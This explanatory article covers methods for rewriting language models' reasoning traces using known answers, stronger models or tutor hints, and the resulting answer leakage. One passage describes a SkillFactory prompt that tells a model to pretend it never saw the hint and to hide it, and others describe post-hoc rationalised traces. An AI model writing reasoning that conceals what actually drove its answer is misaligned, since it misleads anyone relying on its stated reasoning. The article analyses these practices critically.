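# Rewriting a model's reasoning traces with a stronger model or feedback, and the risk of leaking the answer

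## What it means to rewrite a reasoning trace and to leak the answer

When a language model solves a problem in writing, it usually writes out its working before the answer. This working is called the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It is ordinary text, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), in which the model sets up the problem, tries steps and sometimes abandons them. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) gave its model a template that put the reasoning in one pair of tags and the answer in another. The company rewarded correct answers in the right format and did not constrain how the model reasoned.

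Developers also train models on traces, because a model that learns to reproduce good traces tends to solve more problems. They collect traces in large numbers, and many are faulty. Rewriting means replacing part or all of a trace before it is used for training. The rewriter may be a stronger model, or the same model with extra information. A verifier (a program or model that judges whether an answer or a step is right) may supply feedback on what went wrong. The model that trains on the result is called the student.

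The extra information creates the risk, because the most convenient thing to give a rewriter is the correct answer. A rewriter with the answer in its prompt can produce a trace that ends correctly but doesn't show how to find the answer, which the student will have to do when it later faces questions without one.

### Sampling, filtering and training

Rewriting adds a step to a simpler recipe. For each question with a known answer, a model writes several traces. A correctness filter keeps the traces whose final answer matches the known one or, for programming questions, whose program passes the tests. The student model then undergoes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training to reproduce the kept traces token by token. When the traces come from another model, this is a form of distillation. DeepSeek-AI ran a round of this filtering and fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement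 learning, which is training by trial and reward.

Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, used this recipe to prepare an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The model attempted most of the 1,076 training inputs twice and solved 959 of them. Nguyen and Trinh added correct traces from some of the benchmark's public evaluation tasks, then removed traces that hit the token limit, looped, or contained phrases such as "best guess" near the end. They kept the shortest of the remaining traces, 1,036 in all. A language-model agent later read all 1,144 traces in this set and the next one and removed 16, including seven with contradictions and one that asserted a rule without justifying it. Judging by this rough audit, the final-answer check had let through few bad derivations.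 However, all of these traces were answer-blind, meaning that the model wrote them from the puzzle alone.

### Where the supply of correct traces runs out

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of solving a given problem in one attempt. The chance that *k* independent attempts contain at least one correct trace is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

When *p* is 1%, eight attempts yield a correct trace less than 8% of the time, and it takes 69 attempts to raise the chance above 50%. In *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026) took 6,200 mathematics problems that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had failed at its first attempt and sampled eight more traces for each. They obtained a correct trace for 2,168. The other 4,032 problems added nothing to the training set, though the model presumably had the most to learn from them. *Aryabhata* (2025),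 which describes a model for the mathematics in India's JEE entrance examination, reports 31,470 questions on which all four samples failed. The model's developers left these out of fine-tuning and used them only in reinforcement learning.

The surviving examples therefore tend to come from easy problems. In Nguyen and Trinh's data, a correct trace of at most 16,000 tokens existed for 619 of 935 training inputs, but for only 4 of 113 inputs from the harder evaluation set.

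Reinforcement learning stalls on the same problems. In a widely used variant, the model attempts each question several times, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. When every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the update is zero. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) call this the learning cliff in *Off-Context GRPO*. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained on 64,000 prompts with eight traces per prompt at each step. Many prompts went through long stretches of training without a correct trace, especially with a weaker model.

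One remedy is to sample more. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a schedule of 2 tries per problem, then 10 for those still unsolved, then 100. But by the formula above, when *p* = 0.1%, even 100 tries have less than a 10% chance of producing a correct trace. Aichberger and colleagues had problems for which none of 512 traces was correct.

This is why researchers are interested in failed traces. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) points out that the filter discards every incorrect attempt, and so loses most of the record of how the model reasons. A failed trace may contain nine good steps and one bad one, and repairing the bad step could take less compute than sampling until the model produces a trace with no errors.

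Traces that reach the correct answer can also need rewriting. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter student on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require linking facts from several passages. The student scored 42.6% on that benchmark after training on its own correct traces, unedited, and 56.2% after training on the answers alone. On a second benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA, the order reversed (52.1% for traces, 47.9% for answers), so the traces did contain something useful, but in a form the student learned badly from.

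### What a rewrite can vary

Anyone who designs a rewrite has to settle who does it, what the rewriter sees, and how much of the original survives.

The rewriter can be the model that wrote the trace, as in the method of Aichberger and colleagues, or a stronger one. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro tutor a smaller reasoning model while that model was writing, then trained an even smaller student on the finished text. A stronger rewriter can often fix an error without being told the answer, but its prose is less like what the student would write.

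What the rewriter sees affects leakage more directly than any other design choice. Material that is available in training but not in use is called privileged information, and pipelines differ widely in how much of it they provide. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes a prompt that gives GPT-5-mini a question and its correct answer, but no attempt, and asks for a summary of the steps that lead to the answer. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a helper model receives the question, one failed attempt and a complete reference solution, and writes a hint. Li and colleagues give their rewriter the verified answer only when the draft was wrong. When the draft was right, the rewriter works from the question, the source passages and the draft, which will usually contain the answer anyway.

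Methods differ in how much of the original trace they keep. The GPT-5-mini prompt keeps nothing, because there was no earlier trace. Mahdavi and colleagues cut a stalled trace back to its last constructive paragraph, insert a hint and let the model continue. Aichberger and colleagues pick an uncertain step, replace it, keep everything before it and discard everything after it. The model then finishes the solution under the original prompt, without seeing the answer. Only the replacement step is written with the answer in view, which confines the answer's influence to that step. Li and colleagues tested the value of the draft by withholding it from their rewriter, and the student's score fell from 58.4% to 55.4% on MuSiQue and from 68.6% to 48.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. They tested one student on one kind of task, but a 20-point drop is hard to attribute to noise.

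### One problem, three traces

A shop sells pens at 3 dollars and notebooks at 5 dollars. A customer buys 14 items and pays 54 dollars. How many notebooks did the customer buy? The known answer is 6.

| Version | Trace | Final answer | Correctness filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | If all 14 items were pens, the bill would be 42 dollars. The real bill is 12 dollars higher. A notebook costs 5 dollars, and 12 ÷ 5 is a little over 2. | 2 | Rejects |
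| Honest repair | If all 14 items were pens, the bill would be 42 dollars. The real bill is 12 dollars higher. Swapping a pen for a notebook keeps the count at 14 and adds 5 − 3 = 2 dollars. So there were 12 ÷ 2 = 6 swaps. | 6 | Accepts |
| Repair from the answer | The customer bought 6 notebooks, which cost 30 dollars. That leaves 24 dollars, enough for 8 pens. 6 + 8 = 14 items, as required. | 6 | Accepts |

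The honest repair keeps the two sound sentences of the failed attempt and corrects the division. The same reasoning would work for 20 items and 76 dollars. The repair made from the answer is a rationalisation, meaning reasoning written to justify an answer already known. Its arithmetic is correct, so it would pass both the correctness filter and a verifier that checked each calculation, but it gives no reason to begin with 6.

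A trace that used trial and error, testing 4 notebooks (50 dollars), then 5 (52 dollars), then 6, would also start from guesses. But it would show the search, and a student could use the same method on a new problem.

### Two grades of answer leakage

Answer leakage occurs when the correct answer, or its influence, enters a trace that should not depend on it. Sometimes the leak is explicit, as in the last row of the table. Developers already screen for the most obvious cases. For example, *Fisher-R1* (2026), a paper on training models to run statistical tests, describes a step that removes answer-key leakage from both the prompts and the texts the student model learns to reproduce.

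In the other grade of leakage, the trace doesn't state the answer early. Suppose the repair began, "Split the bill into 30 dollars for notebooks and 24 dollars for pens." The number 6 now appears only at the end, so a search for an early statement of the answer would find nothing. Yet nothing in the question suggests 30 and 24 over 25 and 29 or 35 and 19. The rewriter used the answer to choose the split without stating it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that a trace can contain none of the answer's words while the answer still guides the choice of each token. Deleting the answer from a trace therefore removes only outright leakage.

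Two other problems have similar names. Benchmark contamination means that test questions have entered the training data, so the test no longer measures anything. Nguyen and Trinh, for example, trained one of their models on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, and state that its local scores on those tasks are meaningless as a result, while the hidden tasks remain a fair test. Contamination inflates scores, whereas answer leakage into traces tends to lower them and can do so even when training and test problems don't overlap. Leaks of personal data, in which a model discloses private facts from its training texts or a user's prompt, are also a separate subject, because the answers in a training set are not secret and its developer has them from the start.

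### Two distributions

Let *q* be a question, *a* its correct answer and *c* a reasoning trace. In use, a model sees only the question, so it samples its trace from P(*c* | *q*). An answer-conditioned rewrite is sampled from P(*c* | *q*, *a*), because the prompt includes the answer and asks the model to reach it. The difficulty is that the student trains on traces from P(*c* | *q*, *a*) but must then generate its own without seeing *a*.

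The correctness filter also selects traces by their answer, but it leaves the relative odds of the correct traces unchanged. It removes the traces that end wrongly and rescales the rest, so that each remaining trace has probability P(*c* | *q*) / *p*, where *p* is again the chance of success. If one correct solution was five times as likely as another before filtering, it still is afterwards. Putting the answer in the prompt changes those odds. For example, a model that has only the question is unlikely to begin with "The customer bought 6 notebooks", but this is a natural opening for a model whose prompt includes the 6.

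Agrawal and colleagues give a way to measure the gap. On hard competition problems, supplying a full worked solution as a prefix raised their model's average success rate from 0.091 to 0.790. They also consider the ratio of a trace's probability without such guidance to its probability with it, and prove that over correct guided traces this ratio averages the unguided success rate divided by the guided one. For a problem with exactly those two rates, the average is about 0.12. The ratio for a single trace stays close to one if the hint is light and the model does most of the reasoning itself, but falls far below one if the hint gives away the proof and the model copies it.

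Training is on-policy when the text is what the student would produce from the question alone, and off-policy otherwise. According to Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, the usual drawback of off-policy training is that the student practises in situations its teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it drifts further and further from anything it has seen. Even a trace the student generated can be off-policy, if the prompt contained the answer. When Liao and colleagues sampled solutions with a hint in reinforcement learning but computed the update as if there had been no hint, the update behaved like an off-policy one and training became markedly less stable.

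Off-policy text can be useful training data. DeepSeek-AI trained several smaller models on the output of its large one, with strong results, and Aichberger and colleagues accept the shift their method introduces on the grounds that supervised fine-tuning does not require on-policy data. When a stronger model writes a trace without seeing the answer, its steps are still based on the question, so a student can at least in principle learn to reason the same way. The jump to 6 notebooks, however, depends on the answer, which the student will never be given. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of trace in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, using the same problems and the same generator. Students trained on answer-conditioned traces did clearly worse at mathematics, although every trace in both sets had passed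 the same correctness filter.

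## Writing a new trace with the answer in view

The most direct way to use a known answer is to put it in the prompt, ask for reasoning that reaches it, and ignore whatever the model wrote before. The best-known method of this kind is the Self-Taught Reasoner (*STaR*), from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). They started with about ten worked examples, thousands of questions with answers but no reasoning, and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that could barely reason in writing.

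### STaR's loop

One round of STaR goes as follows.

1. The model attempts every training question with the worked examples at the top of its prompt, and writes a trace and then an answer.
2. A correctness filter keeps the traces that end in the right answer.
3. The model tries its failed questions again with the right answer in the prompt. For a multiple-choice question, the hint is the word "(CORRECT)" beside the right option.
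4. The same filter keeps the hinted traces that end in the right answer.
5. The developers remove the hint, so that the training text shows the plain question followed by the trace.
6. They fine-tune the original model on both sets of traces and start the next round with the result.

The rounds continue until accuracy levels off. Every round fine-tunes the original GPT-J afresh, which limits overfitting.

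Without the hinted retry, the loop stalls because the model trains only on questions it has already solved. Once it solves no new questions in a round, the next training set is much like the last. Zelikman and colleagues called the retry rationalisation and recommended it because a model that has the answer can reason backwards, which makes a useful trace easier to find.

Removing the hint in step 5 creates the mismatch between training and use described earlier, but leaving hints in causes a different problem. In some runs, Zelikman and colleagues included hinted examples in the training text so that the model wouldn't lose the ability to use hints, and the model learned that the final answer always matches the hint. When asked where Billy might have been while waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it gave reasons for an airport but answered "train station", the option marked correct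 in the hint.

They ran the loop with and without the hinted retry on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Test | Accuracy without hints | Accuracy with hints |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| CommonsenseQA, no worked examples in the fine-tuning text | 60.9% | 69.9% |
| GSM8K | 10.1% | 10.7% |

For comparison, GPT-J reached 60.0% on CommonsenseQA when fine-tuned to give answers without reasoning, and GPT-3, about 30 times larger, reached 73.0%. The GSM8K row provides little evidence about the effect of hints, because hinted traces covered only 0.5% of the training questions, or about 37 problems, and the run with hints continued for ten more rounds.

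Hints helped most visibly in a third task, adding two numbers of up to five digits. After one round with hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%, and the model went on to learn sums of several lengths at once. Without hints, it had to master each length before it made progress on the next. This task suits the method unusually well because the scratchpad had a fixed format, with one line per pair of digits. Each sum therefore had essentially one correct trace, and a wrong trace usually led to a wrong answer even when the model had the hint.

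CommonsenseQA offers no such protection, because a guess is right 20% of the time. Some of the traces that passed the filter were circular. One explained that the answer must be a place to gain knowledge other than school or text, and then chose "meeting" without giving a reason. Crowdworkers preferred the trained model's explanations to the original model's, but that trained model was the version trained without hints.

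### Reverse chain-of-thought generation

STaR uses the hint only as a fallback, whereas many later pipelines give the model the answer for every question. Developers often have large collections of question and answer pairs without reasoning, and want to add it. This is usually called reverse chain-of-thought generation. Peng and colleagues define it as giving a model a query and a fixed response, and having it write a coherent chain of steps that derives the response from the query.

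Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CoTranslator*, contrast this with forward generation, their name for sampling traces without showing the model the answer. The reverse method is attractive because it usually needs only one call per trace, even on problems that the model would rarely solve without the answer. Tang and colleagues used it to write traces for about 285,500 mathematics problems, with one call for each.

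Writing a trace with the answer in view also works when answers can't be checked for correctness. Peng and colleagues took 10,000 queries from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies, and paired each with a polished reply from another model. The "answer" here is a whole piece of writing with no key to check it against, so a developer can't sample traces forward and keep the correct ones.

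In programming, the model is often shown a reference solution, which is a complete working program. Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the reference solutions to the 474 training problems of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and kept the traces whose final programs passed all the tests. For 379 problems, the model produced a passing trace both with and without the reference, so the two sets of traces could be compared on the same problems. A reference solution reveals much more than the numerical answer to a mathematics problem does, because it contains the method as well as the result, and a model can pass every test by copying it.

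Other code tasks are questions about an existing program. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) has GPT-5.4 write training traces for questions about which functions a piece of code calls. The prompt contains the source code, the questions and the correct answers, along with instructions to go through each part of the program, follow variables and their aliases, and work out which function each call reaches. Someone without the answers could follow the same steps, so a trace that keeps to them should be usable by a student. But checking the final answer would not show whether GPT-5.4 had followed the variables or just listed the functions it had been given.

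### What the prompts say

When asked for reasoning that leads to a given answer, a model tends to write something short and confident, so prompt writers often ask for text that looks like a search. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) gives a prompt for cases where only a problem and its final output are available. The prompt calls for a long, informal monologue that raises and resolves doubts, explores alternative approaches, including some it discards, and states the output only at the end. The result may closely resemble reasoning written without the answer, but the model chose the dead ends with the output already in its prompt, so they don't show how anyone would discover that an approach fails.

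Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SkillFactory*, go further and ask the model to conceal the hint. They aim to teach small models to check their work and try again, as preparation for reinforcement learning. They build each training trace from the model's own right and wrong attempts at a question, joined by its comments on each attempt. For questions too hard for their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they add attempts written with the answer in view.

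Their sample prompt asks about the ellipse *x*²/25 + *y*²/9 = 1. A line through one focus meets the curve at P and Q, and the task is to find the perimeter of the triangle formed by P, Q and the other focus. The prompt then adds "Hint: the answer is 20", followed by "Pretend you did not see this and instead reason to this answer." The instructions forbid any mention of the hint, under threat of a penalty. Instead of writing that the hint points to a different answer, the model should write "However, this does not feel right... maybe I should try again" and work towards the hinted answer.

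This problem has a short honest solution, since the distances from any point on the ellipse to the two foci add up to 10 and the perimeter consists of two such sums, which makes 20. But suppose the model slips and gets 18, then expresses doubt because the 20 is in its prompt. A student trained on this text can learn the phrase, but not when to doubt a result, because nothing in the question or the working explains why the doubt appears there.

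Sprague and colleagues then delete every response that contains the word "hint". This takes little compute and removes traces that openly refer to the prompt, but it misses traces that contain "we should get 20" and traces in which the model picks each step to fit the 20 without mentioning it. Peng and colleagues found that instructions to hide the answer can even increase a trace's dependence on it, because the model has to keep track of what it must avoid.

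### The case for showing the answer

The strongest argument for these recipes is that they can supply traces for problems the model would never solve by sampling without the answer. When Zelikman and colleagues added hints in the CommonsenseQA runs, the share of training questions with a usable trace rose from 69.7% to 86.7%.

The recipes also don't use a stronger model, which matters to a developer whose model is already among the best or who isn't allowed to train on a competitor's output. SkillFactory is a partial exception. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote all the reasoning, but Sprague and colleagues took the answers for these questions from the responses of QwQ, a larger reasoning model.

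Blind traces are not always better, either. Zelikman and colleagues tried replacing hints with sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. More traces reached the right answer, but many did so through wrong reasoning, and students trained on them performed worse than those trained on the ordinary unhinted traces. Drawing ten samples also took about ten times as long as drawing one. If a model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, that success may well be a lucky guess, and a hinted trace could contain more real reasoning.

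These are good reasons to want the extra traces, but they don't show that training on them helps a capable model. GPT-J answered only 36.6% of the CommonsenseQA questions before training, so almost any relevant text could have improved it. Lee and colleagues tested the much stronger Qwen3-8B and found that accuracy fell by 4.0 points when they added STaR-style traces, written with the answer in view, to a set written without it.

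### The trace as a hidden variable

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) explains in statistical terms what is wrong with using a hinted prompt. The training data contain a question *q* and an answer *a* but not the trace *c* that connects them, so the method treats *c* as a hidden variable and has to average over its possible values.

Let *p* again be the chance that the model solves a question in one attempt. It equals the sum of P(*c* | *q*) over all traces *c* that end in the right answer. Over *N* training questions, the objective is to maximise

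*L* = (1/*N*) (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_*N*).

This rewards the model for reaching the right answer by any route, weighting each route by how likely the model is to take it. The logarithm gives hard questions more weight than plain accuracy would. The gradient of *p* is *p* times the gradient of log *p*, so maximising plain accuracy would give a question solved 1% of the time a fiftieth of the weight of one solved 50% of the time. Phan and colleagues point out that STaR, by its own derivation, approximately maximises plain accuracy and so tends to stop learning from the hardest questions.

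To improve *L*, one needs its gradient. For a single question,

∇ log *p* = Σ π(*c*) ∇ log P(*c* | *q*),

where the sum runs over all traces, and π(*c*) is P(*c* | *q*) / *p* if the trace ends in the right answer and zero if it doesn't. Supervised fine-tuning on a trace follows exactly the term ∇ log P(*c* | *q*). The formula therefore recommends ordinary fine-tuning on the question and the trace, provided that the traces come from the distribution π.

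Statisticians call π the posterior, the distribution of the hidden trace once the answer is known. Tang and colleagues make explicit that π is also the distribution of traces that were written without seeing the answer and pass the correctness filter. The filter's only drawback is that it takes an average of 1/*p* attempts to get each trace.

A hinted prompt is quick because it samples from a different distribution, P(*c* | *q*, *a*). Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 0.9% by a sound derivation and 0.1% by a guess that happens to work. If the training traces are sampled from the posterior, 90% of them are derivations. With the answer in the prompt, the model might write the derivation 30% of the time and a justification of the guess 70% of the time. Every trace reaches the correct answer in both cases, but a model trained on the hinted set would mostly learn to guess.

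In principle, weighting each hinted trace in proportion to P(*c* | *q*) / P(*c* | *q*, *a*) can correct this. The derivation gets a weight of 0.009 / 0.3 = 0.03 and the guess gets 0.001 / 0.7, or about 0.0014, which restores the balance of 90 to 10. Agrawal and colleagues used the same ratio to measure how much a hint gives away.

Phan and colleagues tried a method of this kind that also trained the hinted model, and it failed in two ways. A trace's weight is the product of one factor per token, and most factors are below one, so long traces received tiny weights. Training then favoured shorter and shorter traces until the model wrote none. Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but the hinted model then learned to write almost exactly what the unhinted model would have written, including its mistakes, and to add the correct answer at the end. In one example, it calculated that a house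 sale had lost 10,000 dollars and then gave the profit as 70,000.

They confirmed this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. In one run, the hinted and unhinted models differed by about 0.61 units up to the final answer and by about 42.5 units within it. The hinted model was not reasoning backwards, but a correctness filter would still have accepted its traces.

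### What TRICE does instead

TRICE, the method Phan and colleagues settled on, uses the hint only to generate an initial trace for each training question, which it keeps in memory. At each training step, the current model attempts a batch of questions without seeing the answers. A new trace replaces the one in memory only if it is correct. The model then trains on the correct traces in memory for that batch.

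This is a simple case of Markov-chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that approach a target distribution, here the posterior, through repeated random updates. Once the model solves a question unaided, its new trace permanently replaces the hinted one. This takes 1/*p* attempts on average, where *p* is the chance that an unaided attempt succeeds, so hinted traces last longer for harder questions. If the model never solves a question unaided, the hinted trace remains until the end.

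A refinement lets TRICE learn from failures too. When a new attempt is wrong, the update raises the probability of the stored trace and lowers that of the failed one. When the new attempt is right, the update shrinks by an amount that grows with the model's accuracy. The refinement makes the gradient less noisy as training goes on, without changing its average.

Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on Google's PaLM 2-M. They tuned a sequence of vectors placed before the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. On 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mostly short reasoning puzzles, TRICE averaged 72.8% and STaR 62.0%. On GSM8K, TRICE scored 74.7% and STaR 53.5%. TRICE also ended with a correct trace for nearly 99% of the training questions on both benchmarks. STaR, even with its hints, had no correct trace for about 8% of the BIG-Bench Hard questions and 20% of the GSM8K questions.

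The gap between the two methods can't be attributed to hints alone, because STaR also trained for many steps on a fixed set of traces and, on most of the puzzles, had memorised them almost word for word. Plain filtering, with four attempts per question made without seeing the answer, is a fairer comparison. It scored 64.6% on the puzzles, but on GSM8K, where the model could already solve many of the problems, it scored 77.9% and beat TRICE.

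Samples from the posterior can also contain bad reasoning. The posterior includes traces that reach the right answer by luck, weighted by how often the model would write them. On one puzzle about fruit prices, the trained model got the order of the fruits wrong and still picked the correct option. Phan and colleagues saw this less often on GSM8K, where a wrong argument seldom leads to the right number.

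On GSM8K, they also compared filling the memory with first traces that the model wrote with and without the answer in the prompt. Training converged more slowly and ended with worse results when the prompt included the answer. They therefore left the answer out for that dataset, and suggested that including it sometimes leads a model to write untrustworthy explanations.

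## Editing the model's own attempt where it went wrong

An editor can keep the correct part of a failed attempt, change the step that went wrong, and let a model write the rest without seeing the answer. This should leak less of the answer than writing the whole trace with the answer in view. Researchers also make such edits to score a student's tokens or to control a model's behaviour, but here the aim is to produce better training text.

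Call the kept text *u*, the edit *e* and the continuation *v*. The model wrote *u* from the question alone, and it writes *v* from the question and the text so far, so only *e* depends on the answer. This simplifies the weight that undoes the effect of a hint, P(*c* | *q*) / P(*c* | *q*, *a*). The factors for *u* and *v* appear both above and below the line and cancel, which leaves

P(*e* | *q*, *u*) / P(*e* | *q*, *u*, *a*).

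In the shop problem, a model might well replace 12 ÷ 5 with 12 ÷ 2 without help, so that edit has a fairly high ratio, while inserting "try 6 notebooks" has a very low one. The cancellation is only approximate in practice, because the editor also uses the answer to decide where to cut. Each further edit multiplies the weight by another such ratio.

An edited trace may also suit the student better. If the student wrote the kept text, that part is on-policy, so the student has less unfamiliar wording to learn.

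### Cutting, hinting and resuming

In SPLICE, the method of Mahdavi and colleagues, a demonstrator (Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking) writes the traces, and a tutor (a set of Gemini 2.5 models of different sizes) edits them as the demonstrator writes. The student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, trains on the finished text. The text the tutor keeps is the demonstrator's rather than the student's, so SPLICE offers the first advantage (less leakage) more than the second.

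For each problem, the loop runs as follows.

1. The tutor reads a human-written reference solution and divides it into ordered substeps.
2. The demonstrator, which never sees the reference, writes its reasoning and then a solution.
3. The tutor compares the solution with the reference five times, without reading the reasoning. If all five verdicts are favourable, the trace enters the dataset.
4. Otherwise, the tutor marks each substep as correct, incorrect or missing. It also finds the last constructive paragraph of the reasoning, such as one that proves a substep, sets a useful subgoal or spots an error. The program deletes everything after that paragraph.
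5. The tutor writes a hint about the first substep that isn't yet correct, then rewrites the hint in the demonstrator's style.
6. The demonstrator resumes from the hint, and the loop returns to step 3. After 15 rounds without success, it abandons the problem.

The strength of the hint follows a ladder.

| Level | Content of the hint |
|---|---|
| 0 | The next goal, in one line |
| 1 | The specific claim to establish next |
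| 2 | A method for establishing that claim |
| 3 | An outline of the whole corrective argument |
| 4 | A full derivation of the step where the demonstrator is stuck |

The level starts at 0. It rises by one when a round fails to beat the highest number of correct substeps so far, and falls by one when a round succeeds.

A constructive paragraph doesn't have to be correct, and the tutor keeps everything before it, so the kept text can include a mistake that the demonstrator later noticed. Since step 3 checks only the written solution, no step checks the accepted reasoning as a whole.

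In early runs, the demonstrator failed to use the inserted hints. It either stopped reasoning straight after the hint or opened the next paragraph with a word like "Wait" and went back to its own approach. To prevent this, Mahdavi and colleagues start each hint with a statement that the work isn't finished, followed by something to verify and, below level 4, two to five questions. They also stop the demonstrator from ending its reasoning or writing "wait", "but", "actually" and similar words for 200 tokens after the hint. These restrictions make the hint more effective, but the start of the continuation isn't quite what the demonstrator would have written. They also discourage the demonstrator from reconsidering when it has just been given a claim it didn't produce.

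### One stalled proof at two levels

Mahdavi and colleagues illustrate the ladder in the tutor's instructions with a proof about cube-free numbers, which are whole numbers not divisible by the cube of any prime. The hints concern a cube-free number *k* = (*y* + *C*)³ / *y*. Suppose the demonstrator has set up the problem correctly but can't rule out the last case.

A level 1 hint suggests choosing a prime *p* that divides the critical expression, *y* + *C*, and writing down the exact inequality that follows from *k* being cube-free. The demonstrator still has to find the inequality.

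Suppose the model then assumes that *y* + *C* contains the factor *p* exactly as many times as *C* does. This is false in general. For example, 2 contains one factor of 2, but 2 + 2 = 4 contains two. The tutor finds no new correct substep, cuts the trace back and moves up to level 2.

The level 2 hint supplies the inequality. If *v*(*n*) is the number of times *p* divides *n*, then

3*v*(*y* + *C*) − *v*(*y*) ≤ 2.

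The hint also includes an instruction for the demonstrator to deduce that *p* divides both *y* and *C*, and a warning against the false assumption. The deduction is now short. Since *v*(*y* + *C*) is at least 1, *v*(*y*) is at least 3 − 2 = 1, so *p* divides *y*. It also divides *y* + *C*, so it divides *C*.

A good mathematician could have thought of the level 1 hint from the question alone, because looking at prime factors is the standard first step with cube-free numbers. The level 2 hint supplies part of the solution. At level 4, the trace would contain a full derivation that the tutor wrote while looking at the reference, and the demonstrator would only have to check it and copy it into the proof. The ladder limits leakage because the demonstrator gets only as much help as it turns out to need.

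The sample hint for level 3 has a different problem. It states that when *y* and *C* contain equally many factors of *p*, their sum must contain more. That is true for *p* = 2 but not for odd primes, since 3, 3 and their sum 6 each contain one factor of 3. A tutor that inserted such a hint would push the demonstrator to build on a false claim. The five checks might reject the resulting proof, but access to a reference solution doesn't guarantee a correct hint.

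### What the edited traces added

Mahdavi and colleagues ran the loop on 2,500 problems, some from the AIME (an American competition with numerical answers) and the rest olympiad proof problems. The loop accepted 2,130 traces, 768 without hints and 1,362 with at least one. They then trained the same student on five datasets and tested it on 90 later AIME problems, with eight attempts each, and 45 later proof problems, with 32 attempts each. Three language-model judges scored the proofs from 0 to 7.

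| Training data | Traces | AIME accuracy | Mean proof score | Proof attempts scoring 6 or more, of 1,440 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited traces, right or wrong | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Unedited correct traces | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| All accepted SPLICE traces | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| SPLICE without faulty texts | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |
| SPLICE also without excessive hinting | 1,790 | 64.2% | 1.14 | 45 |

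With the faulty texts removed, SPLICE beat the unedited traces by 3.9 points on AIME (95% interval 1.0 to 6.9) and by 0.17 on proofs (0.09 to 0.27). It also beat the correct-only traces by 4.6 points on AIME, with an interval that excluded zero, but the interval for its 0.11 lead on proofs included zero (−0.01 to 0.23). Even the best student averaged little more than one mark out of seven on the proofs.

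The correct-only comparison probably overstates SPLICE's advantage. The demonstrator had one unaided attempt at each problem, whereas the loop allowed up to 15 rounds. Several unaided attempts would have solved more problems and produced a larger answer-blind dataset. The correct-only student also had a fault that had little to do with mathematics. It ended 76% of its proof attempts with a tool-call marker, and the researchers had to force 42% of its attempts to a conclusion.

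Mahdavi and colleagues found three recurring defects among the 2,130 accepted traces, although the defective traces had passed all five checks. In 98 traces, a step that shortens very long reasoning had damaged the text. In 18, the final solution included some of the working. In 238, the hints had reached level 4 without any verified progress. Another 10 traces solved a different problem from the one assigned. Removing the faulty texts mainly improved the best proofs. Among attempts that scored at least 4, the share reaching 6 rose from 19% to 33%. Removing the excessively hinted traces mainly helped the student finish, and the number of proof attempts that ended naturally rose from 820 to 927.

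Hints made up only 3.5% to 4.6% of the training tokens, but they accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the initial training loss because the untrained student assigned them such low probability. A small leak can therefore have a disproportionate influence on the student early in training.

The trained student did start writing hints to itself. These self-hints appeared in 30.5% of its proof attempts and in none by students trained without hints. They were mostly stock phrases, and the student still assigned much lower probability to the tutor's real hints than to its own. Right after a self-hint, the student was far more uncertain about its next words than elsewhere, which suggests that it had learned to pause and explore instead of continuing as if it already knew how to proceed. It's unclear whether the self-hints improved its proofs. Attempts with them scored about half a point higher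 overall, but only 0.16 points higher than other attempts at the same problem. Mahdavi and colleagues propose, but have not run, a test that excludes the hints from the training loss. It would show whether the student gains from imitating the hints or only from the reasoning that follows them.

### Revising a student's draft

REDIST, from Li and colleagues, rewrites the student's own drafts on questions that come with several passages of text, some irrelevant. The student, Qwen3-8B in the main experiments, writes four drafts per question, and the program picks one, preferring drafts with the right answer. Qwen3-14B then writes four new versions of it.

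The rewriter receives the answer as a separate input only when the draft failed. That prompt calls the answer a "checking hint" and tells the rewriter not to invent facts to justify it. The prompt for a correct draft states that the draft's answer was right and asks the rewriter to keep the conclusion, so in practice that task is also close to answer-conditioned.

The rewriter can change any amount of the draft, but it changed only 1.15% of the tokens in correct drafts, compared with 29.90% in failed ones. Most of the text in a repair still matches the student's draft, although the rewriter isn't required to keep exactly the part before the mistake.

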